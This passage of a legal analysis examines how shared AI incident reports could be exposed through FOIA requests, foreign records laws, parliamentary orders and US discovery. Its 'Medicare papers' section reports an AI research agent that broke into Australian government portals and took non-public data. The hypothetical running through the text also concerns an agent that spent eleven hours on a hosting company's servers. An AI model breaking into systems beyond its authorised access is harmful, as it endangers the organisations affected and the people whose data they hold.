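The exploit details have been harder to withhold since 2011, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* that Exemption 2, on internal personnel rules, covers only matters such as hiring and pay. Agencies had used it to withhold security weaknesses, and the Navy had used it to withhold maps of where it stored explosives. An agency with a dangerous but unclassified document must now find another ground. Exemption 7 also covers law-enforcement techniques and information that could endanger someone's life, and Justice Alito suggested in *Milner* that "law enforcement" could include preventing crime. CAISI could try that argument or rely on Exemption 4, but the flaw is in another company's program, so the developer may not be able to claim it as its own commercial secret under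 Exemption 4.

### The fight over the testing framework

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have announced a lawsuit specifically over CAISI's records. The nearest case concerns the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing powerful AI models before release. On 7 August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau for the framework, the names of its participants and the legal authority behind it. It sued all four on 1 September.

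The government produced 132 pages within two weeks, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, called the result "very partly" revealing. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found, despite a September agreement between the two sides (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). The refusal became public in early November.

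Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) sets out the grounds:

| Records | Pages | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs about "trusted partners" cleared for early access to a model | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government also wrote that it could not separate out a single passage for release. Some of its arguments look weak. It now argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", but according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a White House official implied in August that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified it in the meantime, which the executive order allows. For Exemption 3 it relies on the 2015 cybersecurity Act, although a policy document is not obviously a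 "cyber threat indicator". Its use of Exemption 5 is hard to reconcile with Protect Democracy's allegation that officials have shared the framework with selected AI companies. Its claim that the partners' names come from companies' confidential customer lists is stronger.

No court appears to have ruled on these grounds yet. The case is mildly reassuring for the AI Office, because the current administration is evidently willing to use every exemption it can find to withhold AI records. But another administration could release records that the law allows but does not require it to withhold. And if a judge rejects the broad claims in this case, the government would find it harder to use them to withhold an incident file.

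### What the reporter would probably get

If CAISI held the invented file without classifying it, the four parts would fare very differently:

| Part of the file | Best ground for withholding | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Factual timeline | Exemption 4, relying on *Critical Mass* | Exposed in large part |
| Technical cause and exploit details | Exemption 4, or Exemption 7 if law enforcement is involved | Doubtful, especially before a fix |
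| Commercial secrets | Exemption 4 | Safe, if the developer has kept them private |
| The AI Office's own analysis | Exemption 4 for any commercial secrets it repeats | The rest is exposed |

Valid classification would make all four parts much safer from the reporter, but it would also keep the exploit from many of the people who could fix it. CAISI could also black out the names of junior staff and customers under the personal privacy exemptions. The analysis is the easiest part for the Office to protect, because the Office can leave it out of the copy it sends to Washington.

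## Public-records requests and parliamentary orders outside the United States

A reporter who gets little from the US government can request the same file from the UK, Australia or the EU. The United States has no general exemption for information that a foreign body supplied in confidence, so CAISI would have to classify the file or find another ground for withholding each part. The UK, Canada and Australia each have an exemption for such information, and the EU has one for international relations. Their copies are therefore safer from records requests than the American one, though by different margins. But a parliament that orders a government to produce a document does not normally have to respect exemptions in a public-records law.

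### Britain's public-interest test

AISI's parent department must answer requests for the institute's records under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Anyone in the world can make a request, and the department normally has 20 working days to reply. Parliament kept another government science body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, outside the Act when it created the agency in 2022, but it has not done the same for AISI.

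Section 27(2) of the Act exempts confidential information obtained from another state or from an international organisation. Information is confidential while the terms on which Britain obtained it require secrecy, or while the supplier can reasonably expect secrecy in the circumstances. The Act's definition of an international organisation includes its organs, so information from the AI Office should qualify. The exemption would then cover all four parts of the invented file, and the department would not need to prove that releasing them would cause harm.

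However, the exemption is "qualified", which means the department can rely on it only if the public interest in withholding the information outweighs the public interest in disclosing it. If the two are equal, the department cannot rely on the exemption.

Section 27(1) is a separate exemption for disclosures that would harm Britain's relations with another state or an international organisation. It covers documents Britain wrote itself, such as AISI's notes of a call with Brussels. Panopticon's *EXTRAORDINARY RENDITION*, a barristers' blog post on a later tribunal case, explains that the risk of harm must be "real and significant" but need not be more likely than not. This exemption is also subject to the public-interest test.

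Two further exemptions protect the developer's secrets. Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would harm someone's commercial interests, again subject to the public-interest test. Section 41 covers information the department obtained from someone else if that person "or any other person" could sue for breach of confidence over its disclosure. That wording helps the developer, which might be able to sue even though AISI got the file from Brussels. Section 41 is formally an absolute exemption, so the public-interest test doesn't apply, but a court would consider the public interest when deciding whether a breach of confidence is actionable, which makes the difference from section 43 smaller than it looks.

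The Act does not require the department to consult the AI Office or the developer before releasing the file. The government's code of practice encourages consultation, and officials usually consult. If the department refuses a request, the reporter can ask it to reconsider, complain to the Information Commissioner, and then appeal to a tribunal. A cabinet minister can override an order to disclose, but a 2015 Supreme Court ruling on Prince Charles's letters to ministers made that much harder.

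No tribunal appears to have ruled yet on a request for AISI's incident records. AISI's own incident happened only in late July 2026, and each stage of a dispute can take months. A request about that incident would test different exemptions from a request about the invented file. AISI produced its own logs rather than obtaining them from anyone else, so sections 27(2) and 41 would protect only what the developers had supplied. To withhold the rest, the department would have to argue that releasing it would harm commercial interests, help criminals or damage relations with another country.

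### The rendition papers

In *All Party Parliamentary Group on Extraordinary Rendition v The Information Commissioner* (2011), the Upper Tribunal considered how much weight a foreign government's wish for secrecy carries in Britain. The group's members, MPs and peers, were investigating Britain's part in rendition, the transfer of detainees between countries outside the legal process. In 2008 they asked the Ministry of Defence for its understandings with Iraq, Afghanistan and the United States about prisoners whom British forces handed over.

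The ministry released the Afghan agreement. It withheld the Iraqi one because Iraq had asked for confidentiality, and discovered much later that the text was already public. It refused to release the American papers, arguing that disclosure would damage Britain's most important alliance. More than a year after the first request, it added that finding them would cost too much.

The tribunal dealt with the cost argument first. A central government department may refuse a request that would take more than £600 of staff time, which is 24 hours at £25 an hour, and the ministry had estimated 42 hours. The judges held that the estimate was unreasonable because it assumed a search for every document that mentioned the understandings, when the group wanted only their terms. On cost grounds, AISI would find it much harder to refuse a request for the AI Office's report by name than a request for "everything"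 on an incident.

The Upper Tribunal said it would decide for itself whether disclosure would harm foreign relations, giving appropriate weight to the government's evidence. It compared the prisoner agreements with two earlier cases. In one, about British arms contracts with Saudi Arabia, a tribunal had accepted that a secretive government would share less if Britain published its papers. The other, which the Upper Tribunal thought was closer, was the Binyam Mohamed litigation over the seven CIA paragraphs. It doubted that an agreement to protect detainees' rights could be confidential at all, and noted that the United States has its own tradition of freedom of information. It wanted "cogent evidence" that a particular government would have strong concerns about disclosure.

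The judges even suggested that a strong foreign objection could help the requester. If another government refused to let anyone read its promise to treat prisoners lawfully, the public would have more reason to want to know whether the promise could be trusted.

The tribunal reached no final decision on the American agreement, because it had not seen the document or heard full argument. Its remarks are a guide to how judges may reason, not a ruling that Britain must publish such agreements. It did order the ministry to release more of a separate document, a British review of detention practices, because it found some of the ministry's claims of diplomatic harm unconvincing given what was already public. It let the ministry withhold the review's legal annex, because the public interest in frank legal advice outweighed even the serious public interest in disclosure.

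The case for secrecy is stronger for an AI incident report than for a prisoner agreement. Few people would say that the public has a right to a working exploit, and a company's training methods have nothing to do with anyone's human rights. The tribunal's reasoning applies much better to the confidentiality arrangement between AISI and the AI Office than to the reports exchanged under it. If the two bodies agreed never to use a report against a developer, for instance, a requester could argue that the public should be able to read that promise.

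The reasoning might also apply to the timeline. The EU has a public-records law, so the department could not easily describe it as a secretive partner that would be shocked by disclosure. The department would need a letter from the Office explaining what harm releasing particular passages would do.

Requesters sometimes lose, as in *Savic v ICO, AGO & CO* (2017), where the Upper Tribunal judges agreed that the public interest favoured withholding most of the Cabinet Office material under section 27. Section 23 also absolutely exempts any document supplied "directly or indirectly" by a listed British intelligence agency. The list includes GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and the National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ. The invented file would therefore be far safer from requests if it reached AISI through the Centre, although the AI Act's gateway might not allow the Office to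 send it that way.

### The AI Office's own copy

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right of access to documents held by the EU institutions. If one of those institutions holds the original file on an AI incident, a reporter in New York might need a colleague in Paris to request it.

Article 4(1) requires an institution to refuse access if disclosure would undermine the protection of international relations, public security or certain other interests. It contains no public-interest test. The leading case is *Sison v Council* (C-266/05 P), which the Court of Justice decided in 2007. The Council had put José María Sison, a Filipino communist leader living in the Netherlands, on a list of people whose assets banks had to freeze. He asked for the documents behind the decision and the names of the states that had supplied some of them, and the Council refused to release anything.

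The Court upheld the refusal. It held that the Council has wide discretion to decide whether disclosure would damage international relations. Judges check that it followed the procedure, gave reasons, got the facts right and made no obvious error, but they do not make the assessment again themselves. Sison's need for the papers to defend himself made no difference, because the regulation gives access to the public in general. The Court also held that a state which supplies a "sensitive" document can insist that the Council keep the state's identity secret. (Sensitive documents are those classified at the higher levels, and Article 9 forbids an institution to release one without the originator's consent.)

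*Sison* would strongly protect a report that AISI sent to Brussels, but it is less useful for the invented file, which came from a private company. For that file, the AI Office would rely mainly on Article 4(2), which protects commercial interests, legal advice and investigations "unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure". The Court has let the Commission presume, without examining each document, that releasing files from cartel investigations would do harm. The Office would probably ask for the same presumption for AI investigations, but the EU courts do not appear to have decided whether it applies.

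The regulation requires the Office to consult the developer unless the answer to a request is clear. With the same exception, a member state must consult the Office when someone asks the state for a document that came from an EU institution. This partly fills the gap that Article 78 of the AI Act leaves on consultation. The member state still decides under its own law.

If an EU institution refuses access, the requester can ask it to reconsider and then go to the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman, whose recommendations are not binding.

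### Canada and Australia

Canada's Access to Information Act gives foreign information the strongest protection of the four laws. Under section 13, the head of a government institution "shall refuse" to disclose a record containing information obtained in confidence from a foreign government, an international organisation of states, or an institution of either. This applies even if disclosure would cause no harm or would serve the public interest. The information may be released only if its source consents or makes it public.

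Read literally, the second exception depends on who published the information. If CAISI released the timeline to an American newspaper, Canada's copy would stay protected, because Canada got the file from the AI Office, which had not published it. In Britain, the same release would make secrecy much harder to defend.

The Canadian Act has no express rule about consulting the foreign supplier. But in *Ruby v Canada* (2000), a case about a similar section of the Privacy Act, the Federal Court of Appeal held that an agency must make reasonable efforts to ask the supplier for consent. Requesters can complain to the Information Commissioner and then go to the Federal Court. In most cases they could win only by showing that the information was not obtained in confidence, or that the agency should have released the surrounding passages.

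Australia's Freedom of Information Act gives nearly the same protection. Section 33(b) exempts a document if releasing it would divulge information that a foreign government, its authorities or an international organisation communicated in confidence. This exemption has no public-interest test, although many others in the Act do, including the ordinary exemption for business information. Unlike a Canadian agency, an Australian agency may choose to release an exempt document.

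The Australian department does not have to consult the AI Office, but it can take an extra 30 days to do so. If the file contains the developer's business information, the department usually has to give the developer a chance to object. A requester can ask the Information Commissioner to review a refusal and can appeal the Commissioner's decision to the Administrative Review Tribunal.

If the department does release a document, it generally also has to publish it on a "disclosure log", where anyone can read it. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) has posted emails in which OpenAI's staff sent officials a draft blog post and press release before an announcement in December 2025. The emails contain nothing sensitive, but they show that ordinary correspondence with a government can end up online.

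Australia's rules could also change. In early 2026 a government bill to amend the Act was awaiting debate in the Senate, and the opposition Coalition called the bill's changes "unwarranted and undemocratic", according to Medianet (2026). Confidential information from abroad is already well protected, so the AI Office has little to gain from a stricter law and should mainly watch for changes to section 33.

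### Singapore, where nobody can ask

Singapore has no general public-records law. A journalist can ask a ministry for an incident report, but the ministry has no legal duty to hand it over or explain a refusal, and there is no commissioner to complain to. An official who releases the report without permission may commit a crime under the Official Secrets Act.

This makes Singapore the safest recipient in the comparison for a developer worried about journalists obtaining its reports, and may make Singapore's proposed pilot for sharing incident reports more attractive to companies. But the protection depends on the government, whose ministers can publish a report when it suits them, and a developer would find it difficult to learn who in the government had read it. The public also loses a way of checking whether officials acted on a warning.

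The table compares how each law treats information received in confidence from a foreign government or an international body.

| Law | Must the authority refuse? | Public-interest test? | Must it consult the supplier? | Who reviews a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, section 27(2) | No | Yes, and a tie favours release | No, but official guidance encourages it | Information Commissioner, then tribunals |
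| EU, Article 4(1) | Yes, if release would undermine international relations | No | Yes, unless the answer is clear; classified documents need consent | General Court, with limited review, or the Ombudsman |
| Canada, section 13 | Yes, unless the supplier consents or publishes | No | Probably must make reasonable efforts to seek consent | Information Commissioner, then Federal Court |
| Australia, section 33(b) | No | No | No, but it may take 30 more days to do so | Information Commissioner, then a tribunal |
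| Singapore | Nobody has a right to request | None | No rule | Nobody |

In the invented case, the Australian department could refuse the reporter's whole request under section 33(b), including the timeline that CAISI would probably have to release. The department would only need to show that the AI Office communicated the file in confidence, and the Office's letter and the marks on the pages should be enough to show that.

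Sections 41 and 43 protect the commercial secrets in AISI's copy well enough. The exploit details are protected while the flaw is unfixed, because publishing them would help criminals. But a British authority judges a request by the circumstances when it answers, so the reporter would have a much better chance if they asked again after users had installed the fix. Any legal advice in the AI Office's analysis might be covered by lawyer-client privilege, like the annex to the detention review, as long as sharing it with AISI had not waived the privilege. The timeline is the part most likely to be released, particularly if customers of the hosting company still did not know that an agent had spent eleven hours on its servers.

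The AI Office would probably give the reporter nothing while it was still considering a fine. After that, it could justify withholding the commercial secrets much more easily than withholding the timeline.

A reporter's public-records request for this information is most likely to succeed in the United States, less likely in the United Kingdom and least likely in Australia. An Australian senator seeking a parliamentary order would have better prospects than a reporter there.

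### When a parliament asks

The MPs in the rendition case used the Freedom of Information Act, and the tribunal treated them as ordinary citizens. Parliaments can also demand documents under their own powers, which do not come from public-records laws.

In Australia the power comes from section 49 of the Constitution, which gave both houses of the federal parliament the powers that the British House of Commons held in 1901. These included the power to order documents from the government and private bodies, according to a paper from the Parliament of Australia. The Senate made over a hundred such orders between 1901 and 1906, let the practice lapse in the 1910s and revived it in the 1970s, according to The Point's *What are orders for documents* (2026). Governments rarely control the Senate, so they often cannot vote an order down.

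An order typically names a minister, describes the documents and sets a deadline. On 23 March 2026, for example, the Australian Senate agreed to two motions by Senator Fatima Payman requiring ministers to produce correspondence about laws on hate and extremism by 5 pm on 23 April (Parliament of Australia, 2026).

A minister cannot rely on section 33 to refuse such an order and must instead claim public interest immunity, which means arguing that disclosure would harm the public. The constitutional scholar Anne Twomey (2017) writes that the Senate claims the power to require all government documents but accepts that some should stay secret, such as those that could prejudice a jury trial. Senators have also been willing to consider damage to international relations as a ground for refusal.

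Under a rule the Australian Senate adopted in 2009 on evidence to committees, a minister who claims that a document is confidential must also specify the harm that disclosure could do, according to the text published by the Parliament of Australia. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal briefing no. 109* lists this rule alongside a 2003 order on claims that material is "commercial-in-confidence", which similarly calls for the minister to explain any commercial harm. A minister who said only that the European Union had marked a document confidential would not satisfy either requirement.

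Courts do not normally settle disputes between a parliament and ministers who refuse to produce documents. According to Parliament of Australia's *Public interest immunity*, the Senate has never conceded that ministers have the last word, but it has usually gone no further than "exacting a political penalty" when they refuse its orders. Senators can censure a minister or hold up the government's bills. The upper house of New South Wales once suspended the state's treasurer for refusing to produce papers, and the High Court upheld the suspension in *Egan v Willis* (1998).

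Australian governments used to comply with most Senate orders to produce documents. A committee report by the Parliament of Australia (2008) quotes a former Clerk of the Senate, who said that they "generally comply". But in *Senate Speech*, the opposition senator Paul Scarr quoted research showing that compliance had fallen from 48.7 percent under the Morrison government to 32.8 percent under its successor, and said it had once been about 90 percent. Scarr was attacking the government, but the trend is hard to dispute. The chance that a minister produces a given document now looks closer to one in three, although orders vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any one of them.

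Other parliaments have similar powers. The British House of Commons held the government in contempt in December 2018 for withholding legal advice on Brexit, and ministers published the advice the next day. In 2021 Canada's House of Commons ordered the release of papers about two scientists dismissed from a high-security laboratory. When the head of the public health agency refused, MPs summoned him to the chamber and reprimanded him. The government went to court to keep the papers secret, then dropped the case when an election was called. So even Canada's firm rule in section 13 may not hold against a majority of MPs. Such a majority is hard to assemble when the governing party controls the chamber, so these disputes tend to happen under minority governments or in upper houses.

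### The Medicare papers

The best recent example involving AI began in June 2026, when OpenAI assigned an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for aggregate health-spending figures, and took both public and non-public data. It reached four Australian government systems in all, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

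OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare payments, at 2.42 am on 10 September, using an address meant for security tips from the public. The company said a model had run commands on the server without a password, read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records, and it offered to brief the agency.

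Staff checked the inbox once a day and found the email on the afternoon of 11 September. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, the same day. Information Age reports that the prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email. Officials held a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September. On 24 September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public after a call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

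By then the government had closed the portal and moved the data. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the deputy prime minister called the information "not particularly sensitive", and that an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. OpenAI apologised on 29 September and agreed to send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary committee, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). He appeared in early October, alongside Anthropic, and described new security measures (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). A parliament can therefore question a company directly, but it would struggle to compel witnesses or documents from San Francisco.

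OpenAI's email was public by the end of September, less than three weeks after it was sent. Bot Mutiny, citing *The Guardian*, reports that ministers released it. On 23 November, after a request from Senator Payman, Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. The papers show that the warning moved slowly through the federal government, and that for a few days the government wanted secrecy more than OpenAI did, because staff worried that the company would announce the breach before they were ready to.

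Payman often uses formal orders for documents, and ministers answer them by tabling the documents. But it is unclear whether this "request" was an order of the Senate or something less formal that Gallagher chose to grant. It is also unclear whether the government withheld anything.

Gallagher probably had some choice in either case. In December 2025 she refused a Senate order for correspondence about spending cuts (Johnson, 2025, *Gallagher defies a Senate order*). Another minister refused an order, moved by Payman, for papers on Australia's social media ban, claiming that release would weaken the government's position in two High Court cases (iTnews, *Gov faces Senate wrath over social media ban secrecy*). The Medicare papers embarrassed officials too, but most of the public's anger was at OpenAI, which may have made the papers easier to release.

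The case shows that a company's notice of an AI incident, and officials' private messages about it, can become public in Australia within 11 weeks. It is not an example of one government breaking a promise to another, because OpenAI wrote directly to an Australian agency about a breach of that agency's own portal, and there is no sign that the tabled papers contained anything from a foreign government.

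### The invented file in the Senate

Suppose a senator moved for an order to produce all correspondence about the agent that broke into the hosting company. The order would cover the Australian department's copy of the AI Office's file. The minister could refuse on the ground that tabling the file might lead the Office to stop sending reports, a reason Gallagher probably lacked. But the file describes a foreign company's failings and contains little that would embarrass Australian ministers. A government that needed Senate votes for a bill could decide that they mattered more than the Office's goodwill, and table the file.

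The developer could do very little about it. A minister who tables papers has no general duty to warn the companies named in them, and parliamentary privilege would make it very hard to stop senators from publishing the file or to sue them afterwards.

The AI Office could help the minister refuse or release less. Senators expect a stated harm, not just a confidentiality mark, so the Office could send a short explanation with each sensitive passage for the minister to read out. For the exploit details, one sentence on how many organisations still run the unfixed program would be more persuasive than a page about trust between regulators. The minister could also table the timeline and offer to show the sensitive passages to a few senators in private. Senators may reject the offer, but it gives those who mainly want to know what happened a reason not to press for more.

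## Court orders to produce shared incident reports

The company whose servers the agent used for eleven hours can sue the developer and ask a judge to order production of the hypothetical file. This is a better way to get it than a records request or a senator's motion. Suppose the company sues in the federal court in San Francisco while CAISI, AISI, the Australian department and the AI Office each still hold a copy.

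### Why an exemption does not stop a judge

A report that is exempt from disclosure under a public-records law may still have to be produced in court. In *Friedman v. Bache Halsey Stuart Shields* (1984), a dispute over a subpoena for a futures regulator's files, the D.C. Circuit held that FOIA creates no privilege against discovery. Legislatures have made public-records exemptions broad because an agency normally cannot consider why a requester wants a document and can hardly refuse later requesters what it gave the first. A judge can consider how badly a party needs the document and can restrict who reads it.

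Congress can also bar litigants from obtaining shared incident reports through the courts, as it did for the reports that companies send under the cyber incident statute. Otherwise a party in federal court can obtain any unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case. Shearman & Sterling's *Antitrust Discovery and International Comity* (2018) points out that these rules set no geographical limit. The timeline, the exploit details and the account of the developer's monitoring are all relevant to whether the developer was careless. The hosting company would have more trouble explaining why it needs to know how the developer trained the model, so the developer should object most strongly to producing those pages.

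### The developer's copy

The hosting company would first seek documents from the developer, which, as the defendant, must produce those in its "possession, custody, or control". A confidentiality arrangement between governments does not change this, because it binds only the governments. The paper company in *St. Regis* lost for a similar reason.

The developer might argue that its root cause analysis is privileged because its lawyers commissioned it. US courts protect documents that a party prepares because it expects litigation, but not documents that it would have prepared anyway. After a hacker stole the data of about 100 million Capital One customers and applicants in 2019, the bank's lawyers had the security firm Mandiant investigate. A federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the customers' lawyers, because the bank would have wanted a very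 similar report even without a lawsuit. A developer that writes an analysis because EU law requires one would struggle to show that it wrote the analysis only because it expected litigation. This would be slightly easier for a developer that reports voluntarily.

### The American agency's copy

The developer has never seen the AI Office's analysis, so the hosting company would have to get it from CAISI. Because CAISI isn't a party to the lawsuit, the company would need a subpoena. Agencies have procedures for answering subpoenas, known as Touhy regulations. They are named after *Touhy v. Ragen* (1951), in which the Supreme Court held that a court could not punish an FBI official for obeying the attorney general's order to withhold files.

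If CAISI refused, the result could depend on where the hosting company had sued. The federal appeals court that covers California held in *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Department of the Interior* (1994) that judges should treat such a refusal as an ordinary discovery dispute, weighing the party's need against the burden on the agency. Some other federal courts ask only whether the agency acted arbitrarily, a standard the agency can meet much more easily. State courts cannot enforce a subpoena against a federal agency, so a litigant there has to ask the agency for the documents and challenge a refusal in federal court.

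CAISI could also claim a governmental privilege. One protects advice that officials give before a decision, and another protects law-enforcement files, but a judge can override either if the party seeking the report has a great enough need for it. Both privileges exist to protect the American government's own work, so they probably do not cover a European regulator's thoughts about a fine.

The state secrets privilege is much stronger, because no amount of need can overcome it. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians who died in the crash of a military aircraft asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused, saying the aircraft had been testing secret electronic equipment, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. After the Air Force declassified the report decades later, the families found that it described poor maintenance,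 and they argued that it contained no military secrets. An appeals court declined to reopen the case in 2005.

To use this privilege for the hypothetical file, the Secretary of Commerce would have to consider the matter personally and then claim the privilege formally. The exploit details might justify the claim until the flaw is fixed, but the timeline would not. *Reynolds* suggests that a judge who defers to the government may never discover that the claim is unjustified for the timeline.

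Most disputes over sensitive documents end with a protective order, which lets a party see them but limits what it may do with them. The judge could allow only the hosting company's outside lawyers and experts to read the exploit details, on a computer with no network connection. Anyone who broke the order could be punished for contempt of court.

A protective order does not guarantee that documents will stay confidential, at least in the federal courts in California. In *Foltz v. State Farm* (2003), the federal appeals court there strongly favoured giving litigants in related cases access to documents that a party had already produced. In *Kamakana v. Honolulu* (2006), it required "compelling reasons" to seal documents attached to a motion that could decide the case. Protecting a real trade secret usually meets that standard, but avoiding embarrassment does not.

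### The AI Office's copy

An American judge has little power over the original file in Brussels. The AI Office could claim immunity, and EU law makes the Union's archives inviolable. A court usually seeks evidence from abroad by sending a letter under the Hague Evidence Convention that asks a foreign court to collect it. But the Convention allows a country to refuse requests for documents before trial, and 13 of the 17 signatories had restricted such requests by 1986, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Society Nat. Ind. Aero. v. U. S. Dist. Court* (1987). Where the Convention doesn't apply, the letter goes through consular or diplomatic channels, which can be "prohibitively slow", according to Mondaq's *Tips for requesting letters rogatory for discovery from foreign jurisdictions*.

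A judge in an EU country has a better chance of obtaining the file. In *Zwartveld* (1990), the Commission refused to give its inspection reports to a Dutch judge investigating fraud at a fish market. The EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission owes national courts sincere cooperation and must produce such documents unless it convinces the Court that disclosure would harm the Union's functioning or independence. If the hosting company sued in France, the French judge could ask the Commission for the file on the same basis.

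### Five factors for weighing a foreign objection

If the AI Office couldn't stop copies held in the United States from being produced in the American case, it could still write to the judge and ask for comity. The leading authority on how much weight such a letter carries is *Aérospatiale*, the Supreme Court's 1987 decision on the Hague Convention.

The case began when a small French aircraft, a Rallye, crashed in Iowa and injured two people. They sued the makers, two companies that the French state owned, and asked for technical documents. The companies answered that the plaintiffs had to go through the Convention, and that a French criminal law forbade handing over the documents for a foreign lawsuit. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Convention is optional and that a foreign law of this kind does not take away an American court's power to order production. Instead, a judge should examine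 each case, with the help of five factors:

1. how important the documents are to the lawsuit
2. how specific the request is
3. whether the information originated in the United States
4. whether the party could get the information some other way
5. how far refusing production would undermine important American interests, or ordering it would undermine important interests of the foreign state.

The Court declined to say how much each factor should count. Four justices thought this too vague. They would have presumed that litigants should try the Convention first, and they feared that judges would weigh the factors badly. Courts have since reached opposite results on very similar requests, which partly supports the four justices' view.

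### What companies told competition regulators

The best evidence of how American judges would treat AI incident reports comes from cases about price-fixing and monopolies. Under the European Commission's leniency programme, a company that confesses to a cartel can escape all or part of its fine. Plaintiffs in the United States then seek the confession for use in their lawsuits.

In *In Re Rubber Chemicals Antitrust Litigation*, Magistrate Judge Zimmerman (2007) refused to order the chemical maker Flexsys to produce its European affiliate's correspondence with the European Commission under the leniency programme. Kumho, a Korean company, had sued Flexsys for shutting it out of the American market. Flexsys had already handed over its papers from the American and Canadian investigations and all the business records that the affiliate had given the Commission, and withheld only the correspondence.

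The request was specific, which favoured Kumho, but the other four factors went against it. The European documents concerned a European conspiracy, and the judge read them privately and found no mention of Kumho. European lawyers and officials had written them in Europe. Kumho could get most of the same information from the Commission's 106-page decision. The Commission had also explained in a letter that producing the documents would discourage companies from confessing and would conflict with Flexsys's obligations under EU law. Zimmerman concluded that any small benefit to Kumho did not justify that harm.

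A federal judge in New York went further to protect the Commission's own work. Merchants were suing Visa and MasterCard over card fees and wanted the Commission's formal charges against Visa and a recording of MasterCard's hearing in Brussels. Judge John Gleeson overturned a magistrate judge's order to produce both, according to *US Court Rules That Confidential European Commission Documents Are Not Discoverable* (2010) by Cleary Gottlieb, the law firm that represented the Commission. Gleeson reasoned in *In re Payment Card* that secrecy encourages outsiders to help the Commission's investigations, and that the order would force the Commission to give "the fruits of its own labors" to American plaintiffs. But he held that the merchants could have the card companies' existing business documents, including any that the companies had shown to the Commission.

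Buyers suing vitamin makers over a cartel asked for what the companies had told six foreign authorities, and the court in *In re Vitamins* (2002) ordered the companies to produce it. The European Commission intervened to oppose discovery, according to the law firm Akin Gump. The companies had supplied the documents voluntarily and did not prove that the authorities had specifically guaranteed secrecy, according to Hausfeld's *The role of comity in antitrust discovery*. The court decided that the American interest in open discovery and in enforcing competition law outweighed the objections from the Commission and Australia.

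Differences in the facts explain part of the conflict. Some of the vitamin information had originated in the United States, and the buyers could not get it elsewhere, while Kumho already had most of what it needed. Expert testimony also made the vitamins court doubt that disclosure would do the Commission much harm. Nobody offered such testimony in the rubber case, so the Commission's prediction of harm went largely unchallenged.

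That prediction matters a great deal for AI because developers make the same one about incident reports. Grasso (2008), in *The E.U. Leniency Program and U.S. Civil Discovery Rules*, sides with the Commission and warns that inconsistent American rulings may themselves deter companies from confessing. This is plausible, because a company deciding whether to confess cannot know how a judge will rule. But a company that expects its partners to confess first has a strong reason to confess to the Commission anyway, so the size of the effect is hard to guess.

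Later rulings have leaned towards secrecy, especially during an investigation. In a 2011 case about flat screens, the court refused to make Hitachi produce the Commission's requests for information, Hitachi's replies, or documents it had given Japan's competition authority. Hausfeld reports that the hardest factor for the court to judge was the conflict between the American interest in enforcement and foreign interests in secrecy. The plaintiffs already had about seven million documents from the defendants, which made it easier to refuse the request.

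### When the copy is already in the United States

Those rulings all concerned copies that companies held. The most worrying case for the AI Office is *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2017), in which the defendant asked for documents that an American agency held.

After the FTC sued the chip maker Qualcomm for monopolistic conduct, Qualcomm asked for confidential answers that other companies had given to the European Commission and Korea's competition authority, and that the FTC also held. The European Commission objected in two letters to the court, arguing that the companies had expected confidentiality when they answered and that disclosure would harm its enforcement work, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Document disclosure in international antitrust investigations*. The FTC objected that some of the documents could identify confidential informants, according to Perlman (2017), *FTC Ordered To Give Docs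 To Qualcomm In Antitrust Row*. A magistrate judge in California still ordered the FTC to produce the documents.

The judge doubted that the five factors applied, because an American agency held the documents in the United States. Even if they did, the letters had not shown that production would break any particular European or Korean law. The court accepted that the Commission's worries were valid but didn't consider them a legal reason to refuse production.

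Accounts differ on how the FTC got the documents. Shearman & Sterling write that the foreign authorities shared them, but Wolters Kluwer says the companies handed them over directly. Wolters Kluwer's account seems right, because the order calls them "dual submission documents". This helps the developer in the invented case a little, because the companies in *Qualcomm* chose to give their answers to an American agency, knowing that it might go to court, whereas the developer wrote only to Brussels.

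The AI Office, though, chose to send its file to CAISI, and that could count against it. In a 2010 air freight case, a court ordered production of a defendant's documents that the US Department of Justice had obtained from France. According to Hausfeld, it did so because the French government had already authorised their disclosure to the Department. The AI Office would reply that it had authorised disclosure only to one agency, in confidence, and not to an opposing party. A judge might accept that, but the Office's position would be weaker than if it had kept the file in Europe.

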